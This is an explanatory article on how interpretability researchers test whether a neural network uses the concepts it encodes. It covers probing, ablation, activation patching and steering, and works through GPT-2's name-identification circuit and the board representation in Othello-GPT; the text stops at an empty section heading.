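# Testing whether a neural network uses the concepts it encodes: experiments that change activations and weights

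## What it takes to show that a network uses a concept

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining, and often altering, the numbers inside it. Much of this research concerns concepts. Developers train a language model to predict text by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the predictions are good, without programming in concepts such as plural nouns or capital cities. Yet researchers keep finding patterns inside trained models that correspond to plurals, cities, and even the positions of pieces on a game board. These patterns do not by themselves show that a model uses the concepts to produce its outputs.

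A pattern inside a network can encode a concept without affecting the network's output. Similarly, the noise of a car engine carries information about the car's speed, and a practised listener could estimate the speed from it fairly well, but muffling the engine doesn't slow the car. To test whether the network uses the pattern, researchers change it, let the rest of the network run as usual, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network were using the concept. This deliberate change is called an intervention.

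### One sentence inside a transformer

When a language model predicts the next word after "The keys to the cabinet", "are" would be right and "is" wrong, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. To predict correctly, the model has to carry some information about "keys" to the position where it makes the prediction.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The model first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words, here five whole words) and looks up a vector for each. A vector is a list of numbers, and these vectors have hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel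 that every layer reads from and adds to, but that does no processing itself.

A layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. At "cabinet", a head computes a weight for each token so far, takes a transformed copy of each token's vector, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at "cabinet". A head that puts most of its weight on "keys" can bring the plural along. The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron compares the incoming vector with a learned pattern, turns the match into a single number, and adds a fixed output vector scaled by that number. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, one layer does this to the stream x:

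x_mid = x + attention(x)
x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at "cabinet" into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. The logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" measures how strongly the model favours the plural. Each component only adds to the stream, so the final vector is a sum. Setting aside a rescaling step between layers, a researcher can therefore calculate how much each head or MLP contributes directly to this difference. The calculation leaves out any influence a component has through later layers.

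A network's weights are numbers set during training, and they are the same for every sentence. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular sentence, so "keys" and "key" produce different activations from the same weights.

The usual account of how activations encode a concept such as "plural subject" is the linear representation hypothesis, which Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain at length in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. The vector at "cabinet" is a point in a space with one axis for each number in the vector. On this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and the point's distance along that direction measures how strongly the network encodes the concept. The same point also lies some way along thousands of other directions, so one vector can encode the topic, the language and whether the noun is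 singular or plural, all at once. It may even encode more concepts than the network has neurons, an idea called superposition. Many standard methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, which has a lot of evidence behind it but is not established.

The word "feature" can also mislead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use it both for a direction inside the network and for the property outside the network that the direction represents. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Finding a vehicle is comparatively easy, and most of the work is in showing that its content is "plural subject" and not "long sentence" or "household objects".

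### What a probe can and cannot establish

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. To probe for plural subjects, researchers would run thousands of sentences through the model, store the vector at the last word of each, label each vector "singular" or "plural", and train the classifier on the labeled vectors. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the property is decodable.

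Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives the exact sense in which this counts as evidence. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

the uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains once one has seen h. A probe's expected error, in the standard cross-entropy measure, can never fall below H(Z | h). So a probe with a low error guarantees that the information is present. This fits an old philosophical tradition, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects to probing, on which representing something is at bottom a matter of carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. The trouble is that smoke does not use the information.

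A powerful enough probe can also learn a task itself, so its accuracy may reveal little about what the network encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this on ELMo, a language model that predates the wide use of transformers. They trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then created a nonsense version of the task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can succeed at this version only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the nonsense version. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real task was weak evidence about ELMo. On a second task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, the hidden-layer probe scored slightly higher on the nonsense version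 (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

Control tasks help show whether a probe's accuracy comes from the activations or from the probe's own training, but not whether the network uses the property the probe detects. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by deleting a property from the activations of BERT, a model that predicts words from the context on both sides, and checking whether its predictions got worse. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the components of the activations along the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label, then passed the remaining activations to BERT's word-prediction step. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

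In the main version, the word was visible to BERT, so its accuracy started at about 94%. The table gives all figures in per cent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removing the property | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
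| Named entity type | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

As the bottom rows show, a probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer, yet deleting that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage caused by deletion. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries only in earlier layers. A harmless deletion therefore shows only that the information is unused from the point of the intervention onwards.

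Later work has weakened the results in the upper rows. Removing fine-grained part of speech meant deleting 585 directions from vectors only 768 numbers long, which probably removed other information too. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the experiment for three of the six properties. For two of the three, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion, so by the method's own standard those results don't show that BERT uses the properties. They then tried two gentler techniques that remove about one direction per category. With these, deleting fine-grained part of speech lowered word prediction accuracy to between 65% and 71%, while random deletion left it at about 94%. So BERT does seem to use parts of speech, but removing them lowers accuracy by 23 to 29 points, rather than the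 82 points reported in the original experiment.

### Ways of changing a network

Deleting a property is one intervention among several, and they support different conclusions.

Ablation removes the contribution of a component, such as an attention head. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. This is crude because later layers may never have received a zero from that head in training, and the network's output can collapse for reasons unrelated to the concept being tested. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many inputs, which preserves whatever those inputs have in common. Resampling ablation replaces it with the head's output on another input, chosen at random, so later layers at least receive a value the head actually produces.

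If ablating a head makes the model worse at predicting "are", the head was necessary in the sense that the rest of the network did not compensate for its loss. The ablation doesn't show what the head contributed. It may have carried the information that the subject is plural, or it may have helped the model process the sentence as a whole. If ablating the head has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't normally use it, since another head may have taken over. Harding worries about both problems, and thinks they get worse with more layers between the intervention and the output.

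Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. For example, a researcher runs a model on "The key to the cabinet" (the source input), stores the vector at "key", and copies it over the vector at "keys" while the model processes "The keys to the cabinet" (the base input). If the model now gives "is" a higher probability than "are", the copied activation was sufficient to switch the verb, given everything else in that run. Researchers usually report how much of the difference in output between the two runs the copy recovers. In causal abstraction, a more ambitious framework, they compare the result with that of the same swap in a hypothesised algorithm. Patching works best when the two inputs differ in a single respect, because the copy transfers everything the vector encodes. It also assumes that the source run had the right value, which Harding considers a real gap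 because the cases most in need of explanation are often the ones where the model has gone wrong.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. In the best-known case, described by Beckmann and Queloz, researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. They held its activation at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. This is good evidence that the direction can change what the model says about the bridge, but weaker evidence about how the model ordinarily works, since the activation never gets that high without intervention.

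A weight edit affects every later input, whereas the other interventions act on one sentence during a single run. Researchers can therefore check whether an edit has side effects on unrelated sentences. If an edit removes a behaviour, that is evidence that the old weights were necessary for it. An edit that installs a new behaviour shows that the new weights are sufficient to produce it, but doesn't show how the network produced the old behaviour.

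That last gap affects patching and steering as well. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, cites earlier work in which a patch changed the output through a dormant pathway, one that played no part in the model's normal handling of the input. A successful intervention therefore shows that changing the activations can change the output, but it takes more evidence to show that the network normally uses them that way.

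### Four questions

It helps to put the same questions to every claim that a network uses a concept:

1. Is the information decodable?
2. Does changing it change the network's behaviour?
3. Is the change the specific one that the concept predicts?
4. Do other tasks reuse the same representation?

The list draws heavily on Harding, who proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property (Information), the system must use that information to perform its task (Use), and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to represent the property incorrectly (Misrepresentation).

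Harding's test for Use is stricter than plain ablation. The intervention must make every plausible probe less certain about the property, while leaving the answers of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. If the output then gets worse, the network was using the information. Nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property, and Harding accepts that experiments will only approximate the ideal and that representation will therefore come in degrees. Even so, she objected that amnesic probing falls short of the standard, and the 2025 rerun supports her objection. Its deletion procedure, she argued, makes the probe totally uncertain when a reduction in certainty would do, and nothing in it protects neighbouring information.

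Her example for Misrepresentation is hypothetical. Suppose BERT marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the network has encoded "waltzes" as a verb. Then moving the activation towards "noun", with everything else unchanged, should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this criterion, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which asks when an internal state counts as a belief, finds it redundant for that purpose. The criterion may be unnecessary in a definition, but it seems well worth keeping as an experiment, because almost any clumsy intervention can make a network perform worse, while very few will correct a particular mistake.

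This is also why specificity is a separate question. If an intervention on "plural" turns "are" into "is" and leaves the rest of the sentence alone, that is the effect to expect if the network uses the concept. If it turns "are" into an unrelated word such as "banana", the intervention has broken something. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) bases a measure of competence on this idea. A competent model's answers should change when an intervention alters a property that determines the right answer, and stay the same when it alters one that does not. For example, the number of the subject determines whether "cross" or "crosses" is correct after "chickens" or "a chicken", but has no bearing on whether an orangutan is a primate.

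Requiring reuse across tasks goes beyond Harding's criteria, which apply to one task at a time. *Representation in large language models* objects to that restriction in a general account, and the objection has some merit. People use the same idea of addition for shopping and for telling the time. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026), a survey of what a representation of concepts should support, uses addition as its example of something available wherever a problem calls for it. In the example of the keys and the cabinet, a test of reuse would check whether the direction that selects "are" also selects "they" over "it" in the next sentence.

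Quirke's experiments show that a component can appear to carry a concept and still fail a test of this kind. He studied attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on simple tasks such as adding and subtracting clock times. In one of the models, Qwen, ablating a small set of heads damaged time arithmetic much more than other tasks. Task information was readable from the heads, and restoring the leading head's original activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. But this head was carrying general context rather than the instruction "add". When Quirke moved its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, and when he moved in an activation from another prompt with the *same* operation, it rose by 1.34. None of the heads he put through this test transferred an operation cleanly.

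Quirke acknowledges limits to the negative result. He ran the full test on about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task. His method detected a known portable state when the receiving prompt left the task open (success rose from 27% to 80%), but the same state had no effect when that prompt explicitly told the model to do the opposite. Some of the failures may therefore be due to limitations of the test.

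### Reasoning-like, and what a sceptic would still want

Grammatical number is a modest example. The more interesting claims concern "reasoning-like" representations, which here means only that the network encodes an intermediate result, a role, a rule or a fact in a form that is available to further inference. In (3 + 4) × 2, the intermediate result is 7. If a researcher finds the 7 inside the network and changes it to 9, the answer should become 18, a number the researcher did not insert. Being the subject of a sentence is a role, and "the verb agrees with the subject" is a rule. Facts raise a further difficulty, which Williams and colleagues take from the philosopher David Chalmers. "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal" can be true or false and has implications, unlike a direction that represents only "Lisbon" or "capital city". How networks build representations of such statements out of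 representations of single concepts is largely an open question.

Even if a representation passes all four tests, a sceptic can deny that the network has the concept, on at least two grounds. One comes from inferentialism, the view that a concept's content lies in its role in inference. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) describes a strong form of this view, in which that role includes the situations where a word is appropriate and what follows from using it. Someone who has the concept of a key knows that keys open locks, that people can lose them, and that a burglar would want one. A direction that flips a verb, and even a pronoun, captures only a very small part of this knowledge.

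The other objection is that concepts have norms for correct use, while a mere cause cannot be incorrect. Beckmann and Queloz collect some replies. One is that training selects internal states for what they do, much as evolution selects hearts for pumping, so a state can have a function and fail to perform it. Other philosophers require only that outsiders be able to judge the use right or wrong, as people routinely do with language models.

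The reply about norms seems fairly strong, but the one a defender could give about inference seems weaker. It depends on how many of the surrounding inferences a model gets right using the same representation, and a handful of interventions can test only a few of them. Harding makes a narrower claim, since her criteria concern what a component of a system represents, and she explicitly leaves aside what a whole person or agent represents. A network could meet all her criteria for "plural" and the sceptic's question about the whole system would still be open.

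## How GPT-2 picks the right name

The most studied circuit in any language model predicts which of two names should complete a sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by today's standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, but it did the task well. Over 100,000 sentences, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

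A model can solve the task by finding the names, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues set out to show that GPT-2 does something like this, and to find the parts that do it.

### Copying an activation and scoring the result

Activation patching needs a second sentence. Changing one word gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". Researchers call the original sentence clean and the altered one corrupted, although both are normal sentences. They measure the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" for each sentence.

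Suppose this difference is 3 on the clean sentence and −3 on the corrupted one. A researcher now runs the corrupted sentence (the base input) but overwrites the output of one attention head with its output on the clean sentence (the source input). The difference rises to 1.5. The standard score is

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

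A recovery of 0 means the copy changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Here the recovery was 0.75, as the odds went from 20 to 1 against "Mary" to about 4.5 to 1 in favour. If several heads form a chain, restoring any one of them can restore all the later ones. The scores of different heads therefore need not add up to 1, and a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that this head contributes three quarters of the effect. A head that normally lowers the odds of the right answer gets a negative score.

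### Following a path from head to head

Copying a head's output affects every later layer that uses it, so you can't tell from the score which route the information took. Wang and colleagues invented path patching to isolate one route. They also set out to break a correct answer instead of repairing a wrong one. Their base input was the normal sentence, and their source input was the same sentence with three unrelated names ("When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to").

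For example, does head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) influence where head 9.9 puts its attention? That depends on head 9.9's query, the vector that it compares with each earlier token to set the attention weights. The test goes like this:

1. Run the model on both sentences and store the output of every head.
2. Run the normal sentence again, with head 8.6 set to its output on the other sentence and all other heads frozen at their normal outputs. The MLPs recompute as usual.
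3. Record the query that head 9.9 would have computed in this run.
4. Run the normal sentence one last time, inserting only that query and letting everything else respond.
5. Measure how far the logit difference falls.

Freezing the other heads blocks any influence that head 8.6 has on head 9.9 through them. Wang and colleagues started from the final logits and found the heads that affect them directly. They then looked for the heads that affect those heads, and continued back towards the input. They found 26 heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

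| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the repetition by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the result to the last word and steer attention away from "John" |
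| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues also checked what individual heads do. They passed names directly through the matrices that a name mover applies to what it attends to, and the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Some of the earlier heads also behaved as expected on strings of random tokens, which suggests that they serve other tasks too.

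The best evidence of what the S-inhibition heads encode comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues copied the heads' outputs from source sentences into the original ones. In a source sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...", the answer is still "Mary", but the repeated name comes first instead of second. The copying changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so on average the model now gave "John" a higher logit than "Mary", although "John" is not the answer to either sentence. The heads must have encoded something like "avoid the name in first position", which is right for the source sentence and wrong for the original.

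They also carried some information about the name itself. With random names in the same positions, the difference fell only to 2.45, and with both position and name reversed it fell to −3.16. Adding a position effect of ±2.31 to a name effect of ±0.99 predicts all the combinations fairly well, so the change had a specific effect rather than causing a general breakdown.

### Does the circuit account for the behaviour?

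Wang and colleagues then tested the whole circuit against three criteria. One was faithfulness, which means that the circuit alone performs about as well as the full model. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on the random-name sentences, left the MLPs unchanged, and still got 87% of the original logit difference.

Faithfulness is too easy to satisfy, however. A stripped-down circuit with only 13 of the heads scored about as well. Suppose a model has two copies of the same mechanism, either of which is sufficient. A researcher who finds one copy has a faithful circuit and half an explanation. Completeness therefore requires that removing any set of heads K should leave the circuit C and the full model M with similar scores. If F is the average logit difference,

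|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit failed this test.

Minimality means that no head is unnecessary. For each head, there must be some set of other heads whose removal makes that head matter. Every head passed, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

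Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on repetition, repeating the other name should confuse it. They put a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift, and GPT-2 small then wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time. When the middle sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit. Still, the errors suggest that these heads mostly register which name has already occurred, rather than who is giving and who is receiving. In the original sentences, the repeated name is also the giver's.

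### When other heads take over

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers by accident. When they ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. From that number alone, the name movers would seem to hardly matter.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Dropout can't be the full explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation between attention layers in models trained without it. The more general term for this compensation is "self-repair". According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), the effect is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

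Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one, and that nothing needs to take over at all. They treat every intervention as a dose λ of the original signal, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is none, and −1 is the signal from the opposite case. A later component's contribution to the answer is then

E(λ) = own + γλ,

with a fixed slope γ. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight. Take one with own = 0.5 and γ = −1. Normally it contributes −0.5, and when the signal disappears it contributes +0.5. It looks as though a helper has stepped in, but the component is responding by the same rule as before.

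Ahmad and colleagues found that responses followed roughly straight lines in four larger models judging statements true or false, whereas an emergency backup should stay flat until the signal gets low and then jump. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach fitted the rule, and all seven were counterweights. This would explain why, in the 2022 results, the negative name movers became less negative after the ablation and one of them, 10.7, began to help. The rule doesn't explain the other three heads, and it holds only for doses between −1 and 1.

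### The baseline is part of the result

Zero, mean and resampling ablation give different results because they leave different amounts of the signal in place, and the amount each one leaves can vary from prompt to prompt.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two ways of corrupting the name sentences. One swaps the second "John" for "Mary", as in the example above, and the other adds random noise to the vector for that word. Different heads appeared important under the two methods. On normal sentences the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name, but under noise they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads gave a recovery of only 0.49 under noise, compared with 1.04 after a name swap. Noise seems to have disrupted the model's process for picking the name as well as removing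 the information, and Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever possible.

The results also depend on the measure and on which word is corrupted. After a name swap, the model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda therefore missed negative name mover 11.10 when they measured probability, but detected it when they measured the logit difference. Altering the two earlier names let them find all three name movers with almost every technique, whereas they missed most of them when they altered the second "John". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task is 79.7%. The 99.3% in the original work is how often the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", even if it gives "the" a higher probability than both.

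The 87% faithfulness score is also fragile. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recalculated it with other reasonable methods and got results from below 0% to above 100%. When they cut individual connections between heads instead of whole heads, which matches the circuit diagram more closely, the median score was well over 100%. The average also hid wide variation between sentences, a few of which scored in the tens of thousands of per cent.

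Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. Replacing a head's output with its average over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the resulting circuit only has to determine which name. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must also include the components that determine that the next word is a name. Because the two methods test different tasks, the spread in faithfulness scores is less alarming than it looks, but a score is close to meaningless unless the method is reported with it.

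### A patch that works for the wrong reason

All the copying so far has involved whole heads. If concepts are directions, researchers will want to copy the activation along one direction v and leave the rest of the vector alone. With v of length 1, the formula is

h_patched = h_base + ((h_source − h_base) · v) v.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can mislead, using a network small enough to check by hand. The network turns an input x into three activations, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. The input reaches the output only through the third activation. The first activation varies with the input but has no effect on the output because its weight is 0. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

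The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 has no component along the third activation. For a base input of 1, h = (1, 0, 1), and for a source input of 5, h = (5, 0, 5). The difference is (4, 0, 4), and its part along v is (2, 2, 0). Adding that part to the base vector gives the patched vector (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch produced this result by joining two activations into a pathway that the network never uses on its own. The variation came from an activation that the rest of the network doesn't use, and the effect came from one that is normally inactive. We would expect the same result if v encoded the input.

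Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same thing in GPT-2's name task. They used an optimiser to search for a direction in the layer 8 MLP, which sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers and plays no significant part in the 2022 circuit. Patching this direction from a sentence with the two names in the other order reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. Those weights map at least 2,304 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions to zero, so many directions have no effect on the layer's output.

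A direction in the residual stream did much better. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to give the wrong name the higher logit on average. Patching it without the unread part still reduced the difference by 127.5%. The technique can therefore find a real signal, and comparing the effects with and without the unread part helps show whether a given direction is one.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a good representation will usually have an ignored part too. They apply the removal test to the third activation in the toy network, which clearly determines the output. Removing the part that later weights ignore changes the direction from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along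 the new direction moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5, so a good direction fails the test because it keeps only 20% of its effect.

This calculation uses the shortened vector without rescaling it. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length gives the full 5. But the remainder of the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues note that a rotation of the toy network's activations swaps the two directions.

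The dispute about GPT-2 is easier to judge. Wu and colleagues point out that patching the MLP direction made the model choose the other name in just 4.2% of cases. They regard this as a failure to find anything, since their own searches on other tasks reach around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components contribute to the choice, so one that shifts the odds halfway is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. That seems reasonable, so the dispute depends mainly on how to interpret the whole-layer result. The layer might really contain two opposing signals that cancel out, which the patch separated, but Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because almost any MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. Their interpretation is the better one for the question of what GPT-2 normally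 uses. The dispute is also a reason for caution about powerful searches in general, which in later work have found perfect matches to this task's algorithm even in untrained models.

### Activations that never occur naturally

The toy network could never produce the patched vector (3, 2, 1) by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that such vectors are common in intervention experiments. Suppose all natural activations for some concept lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside. Grant and colleagues measured such departures from natural activations in three popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of learned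 directions.

Pushing activations outside their natural range is sometimes harmless. If later layers respond only to whether a number is positive or negative, an unusually large positive value has the same effect as an ordinary one. In other cases, the change activates neurons that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which one neuron is inactive for every natural input of classes A and B. They then added the average difference between the classes to the class B activations, a standard way of steering. The network classified both kinds of class B input as A, but it did so for one kind only because the change activated the inactive neuron. A researcher looking only at the outputs would have counted both as successes. A patch can also appear to work in one context and cause an error in another, and nobody can test every context.

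To partly fix this, they add a penalty when searching for directions, to keep patched activations close to natural ones with the same properties. In an artificial task, their measure of distance from natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy, and the directions worked better on examples unlike those used in the search. They don't claim that the penalty eliminates hidden pathways, and they have no general way to tell which departures from natural activations are harmful.

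### The same task in other networks

GPT-2's circuit is now a standard exercise, so it is less useful as a blind test for AI systems that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists heads 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers and head 10.7 as a negative name mover, but credits the discovery to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research, where most of the work took place.

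*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) extends the task to six models: three sizes of GPT-2, LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. In each model, changing the activations within a selected subspace almost completely reversed the choice of name, while changing them along the single direction in which they vary most had no effect.

The heads themselves are much less stable. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that can carry the answer at the last word. They copied the outputs of those heads from a sentence in which the other name was repeated, and required the model to switch to that sentence's answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads, which doesn't conflict with the original 26, because most of those supply or modify the signal that these three deliver. Five models with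 the same architecture, trained from different random starting points, needed two heads each. Ten training runs of another small model, Pythia-160m, all reached 91 to 99% accuracy, but the smallest set found ranged from one head to five.

Small samples make such counts unreliable. When a claim that some number of heads was enough was wrong by half a percentage point, the usual estimate from 100 prompts still supported it 38% of the time, and the estimate from 2,000 prompts did so 16% of the time. The mechanism can also keep changing after a model has learned the task. In the Pythia run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training. Over the same period, the share of prompts on which the best single head was enough to produce the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

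## The board inside a network trained on Othello moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The input never included the board itself. They then searched the model's activations for a representation of it.

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and every trapped disc then changes colour. A disc can change colour many times. A list of moves records only where the players placed their discs, so a person would have to replay the game to work out which moves are legal.

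Othello-GPT has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. Nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to C5. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on championship games. The random-game version's top choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues left out every training game that began at C5, one of the four possible openings, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

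### Flipping one disc

Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes mislabelled at least 20.4% of squares, while probes with a hidden layer mislabelled as few as 1.7%. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such a probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. A control experiment partly addresses this concern. The same kind of probe mislabelled about 26% of squares when it read an untrained network, so training had made the board much easier to recover.

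To find out whether Othello-GPT uses this information, Li and colleagues edited it:

1. Run the network on a partial game as far as layer 4, and take the activation vector x at the last move.
2. Choose a square and a new state for it, such as black instead of white at E6.
3. Change x in small steps until the probe labels E6 black. Each step is x ← x − α ∂L/∂x, where L measures how far the probe's output is from the altered board and α sets the step size. The probe itself stays fixed.
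4. Let the network compute the next layer, change the result in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
5. If the altered board has N legal moves, compare them with the network's N highest-ranked moves.

The score counts illegal moves that the network ranked too high plus legal moves that it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the unedited network averaged 2.68 errors measured against the altered board, and the edit reduced the average to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game can reach the altered board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

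These results are much stronger evidence that the network uses its encoded board than a drop in accuracy would be. The researchers changed one disc in that encoding, and the network produced the legal moves for the new board, although they had not inserted those moves. A pathway that is normally inactive could in principle cause this, but it would have to follow the rules correctly on boards that never occur in play.

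The edit has to cover several layers, even though one layer may be enough for reading the board. In one example from Li and colleagues, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, presumably from information the edit had not changed. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper on which successive layers both build the board and use it.

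### "Mine" and "yours"

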